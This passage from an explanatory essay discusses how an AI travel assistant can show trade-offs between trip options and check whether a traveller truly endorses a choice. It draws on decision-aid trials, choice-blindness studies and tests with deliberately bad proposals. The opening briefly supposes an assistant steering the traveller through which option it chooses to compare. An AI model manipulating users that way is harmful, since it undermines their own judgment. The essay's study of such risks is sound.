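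If the traveller asks about E, its price is an advantage compared with B, which costs more, and a disadvantage compared with F, which costs less. An assistant that chose which option to compare E with could still steer her, so there is good reason to let her choose.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the proposal in two experiments. Its system used "weight of evidence", a measure of how much more likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. People decided more accurately with this system than with a recommendation and explanation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to reject its help when it was right. They also focused more on the evidence presented and less on their own background knowledge, which could be a drawback for a traveller who knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that E leaves from a station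 an hour from her house.

One objection to showing people evidence is that weighing it takes longer than accepting a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), which tests a version that shows evidence only on request, cites an earlier comparison in which people decided better without taking longer. But both groups in such a comparison have to make a decision. Reading the case for and against each of five trips would certainly take the traveller longer than letting the assistant book one, so it makes more sense for a few important or unusual trips than for every booking.

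### Patient decision aids

The largest body of evidence on showing people trade-offs comes from health research. Patient decision aids set out the benefits and harms of each option for decisions with no single correct choice, such as whether to have a prenatal test for an abnormal number of chromosomes. Some aids also include exercises that help patients work out what matters to them.

In 2024, Stacey and colleagues updated the Cochrane review of decision aids, which combined 209 randomised trials with over 107,000 participants. According to a summary in *The Meaning of Screening*, aids raised people's knowledge by 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who used them were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. Aids also reduced decisional conflict, which includes feeling uncertain or poorly informed about a choice. The review found no evidence that aids increased anxiety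 or regret.

People were also more likely to choose in line with their values when an aid included exercises for clarifying those values. This result comes closest to showing that people chose the right option for themselves, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a researcher has to find out a patient's values separately from her choice. One way is to ask how she feels about having a medical test and then check whether she has it. A stricter measure also requires her to pass a knowledge test, so that an uninformed choice doesn't count as a match.

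A patient asked about her values after deciding may describe ones that justify her decision, much as people in the face experiment justified choices they hadn't made. If she is asked beforehand, a good decision aid might then change her values. Scoring a chart against people's stated priorities has the same drawback.

We can also learn little about a person's trade-offs from a general attitude. Suppose the traveller says she cares about the climate and books E. If an hour is worth €20 to her and avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth 30 cents, E has the lowest total cost, at €254 compared with €267.50 for F. A simple measure would still count her choice as a mismatch with her stated attitude.

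The results on knowledge are easier to interpret. They show that many people can learn what their options involve, which they need to know to endorse a choice. But an average gain of 12 points doesn't show that each patient understood the trade-off that mattered most to her. The trials are also only indirect evidence about travel assistants. A health organisation can check an aid once and give it to thousands of patients, whereas an assistant makes a new comparison for every trip and can make mistakes each time.

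### Four checks on an endorsement

The assistant can ask the traveller which trip she would take before revealing its own choice. If she picks E and the assistant did too, its recommendation can't have persuaded her. Someone choosing at random from the five trips on the screen would agree with the assistant only one time in five. If she first picks B and then switches to E, the assistant should ask what changed her mind, because she may have learned something or simply deferred to the assistant. Buçinca and colleagues' results support some kind of forcing, but they found no reliable differences between their three designs, so the results don't show that choosing first works better than a short wait.

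The assistant can also estimate how often people approve a wrong choice, the number needed to apply Bayes' rule, by occasionally proposing an option it knows is bad. When the right choice depends on a person's values, it is difficult to know that an option is bad unless another option dominates it. If C has no hidden advantage, such as a direct train, nobody who cares about price, time and emissions should approve it when B is shown next to it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, described earlier, worked in a similar way. People probably approve subtler mistakes more often than the test suggests, since a traveller can easily reject C and still overlook E's emissions.

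One person's results are weak evidence. Even if she rejects all five bad proposals she is shown, her true approval rate for such proposals could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The test therefore works better for a company with many users. The company should tell them in advance that it runs such tests, and the assistant should never buy the bad trip.

Asking her again later can reveal whether she stands by her choice, but her first answer may have influenced the second. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people can come to prefer an option swapped in for the one they chose within seconds of receiving it. Teng and colleagues' chatbot conversations also seemed to affect moral ratings two weeks later, so waiting doesn't necessarily remove the effects of persuasion.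 It would help to show her the trips in a new order without marking the one she took. If she now picks B, she may regret E, or she may like the two about equally.

Finally, the assistant can ask what she gave up by taking E instead of B. It should ask before showing the table again, because Wu's participants could write convincing justifications from whatever was on the page. An answer like "B would have been much cleaner" shows that she knew about the main trade-off, even if she doesn't remember exact figures, and "nothing" shows that she didn't. If she adds that she took E only because she was late for a funeral, she has endorsed that booking, but the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants fast trips in general.
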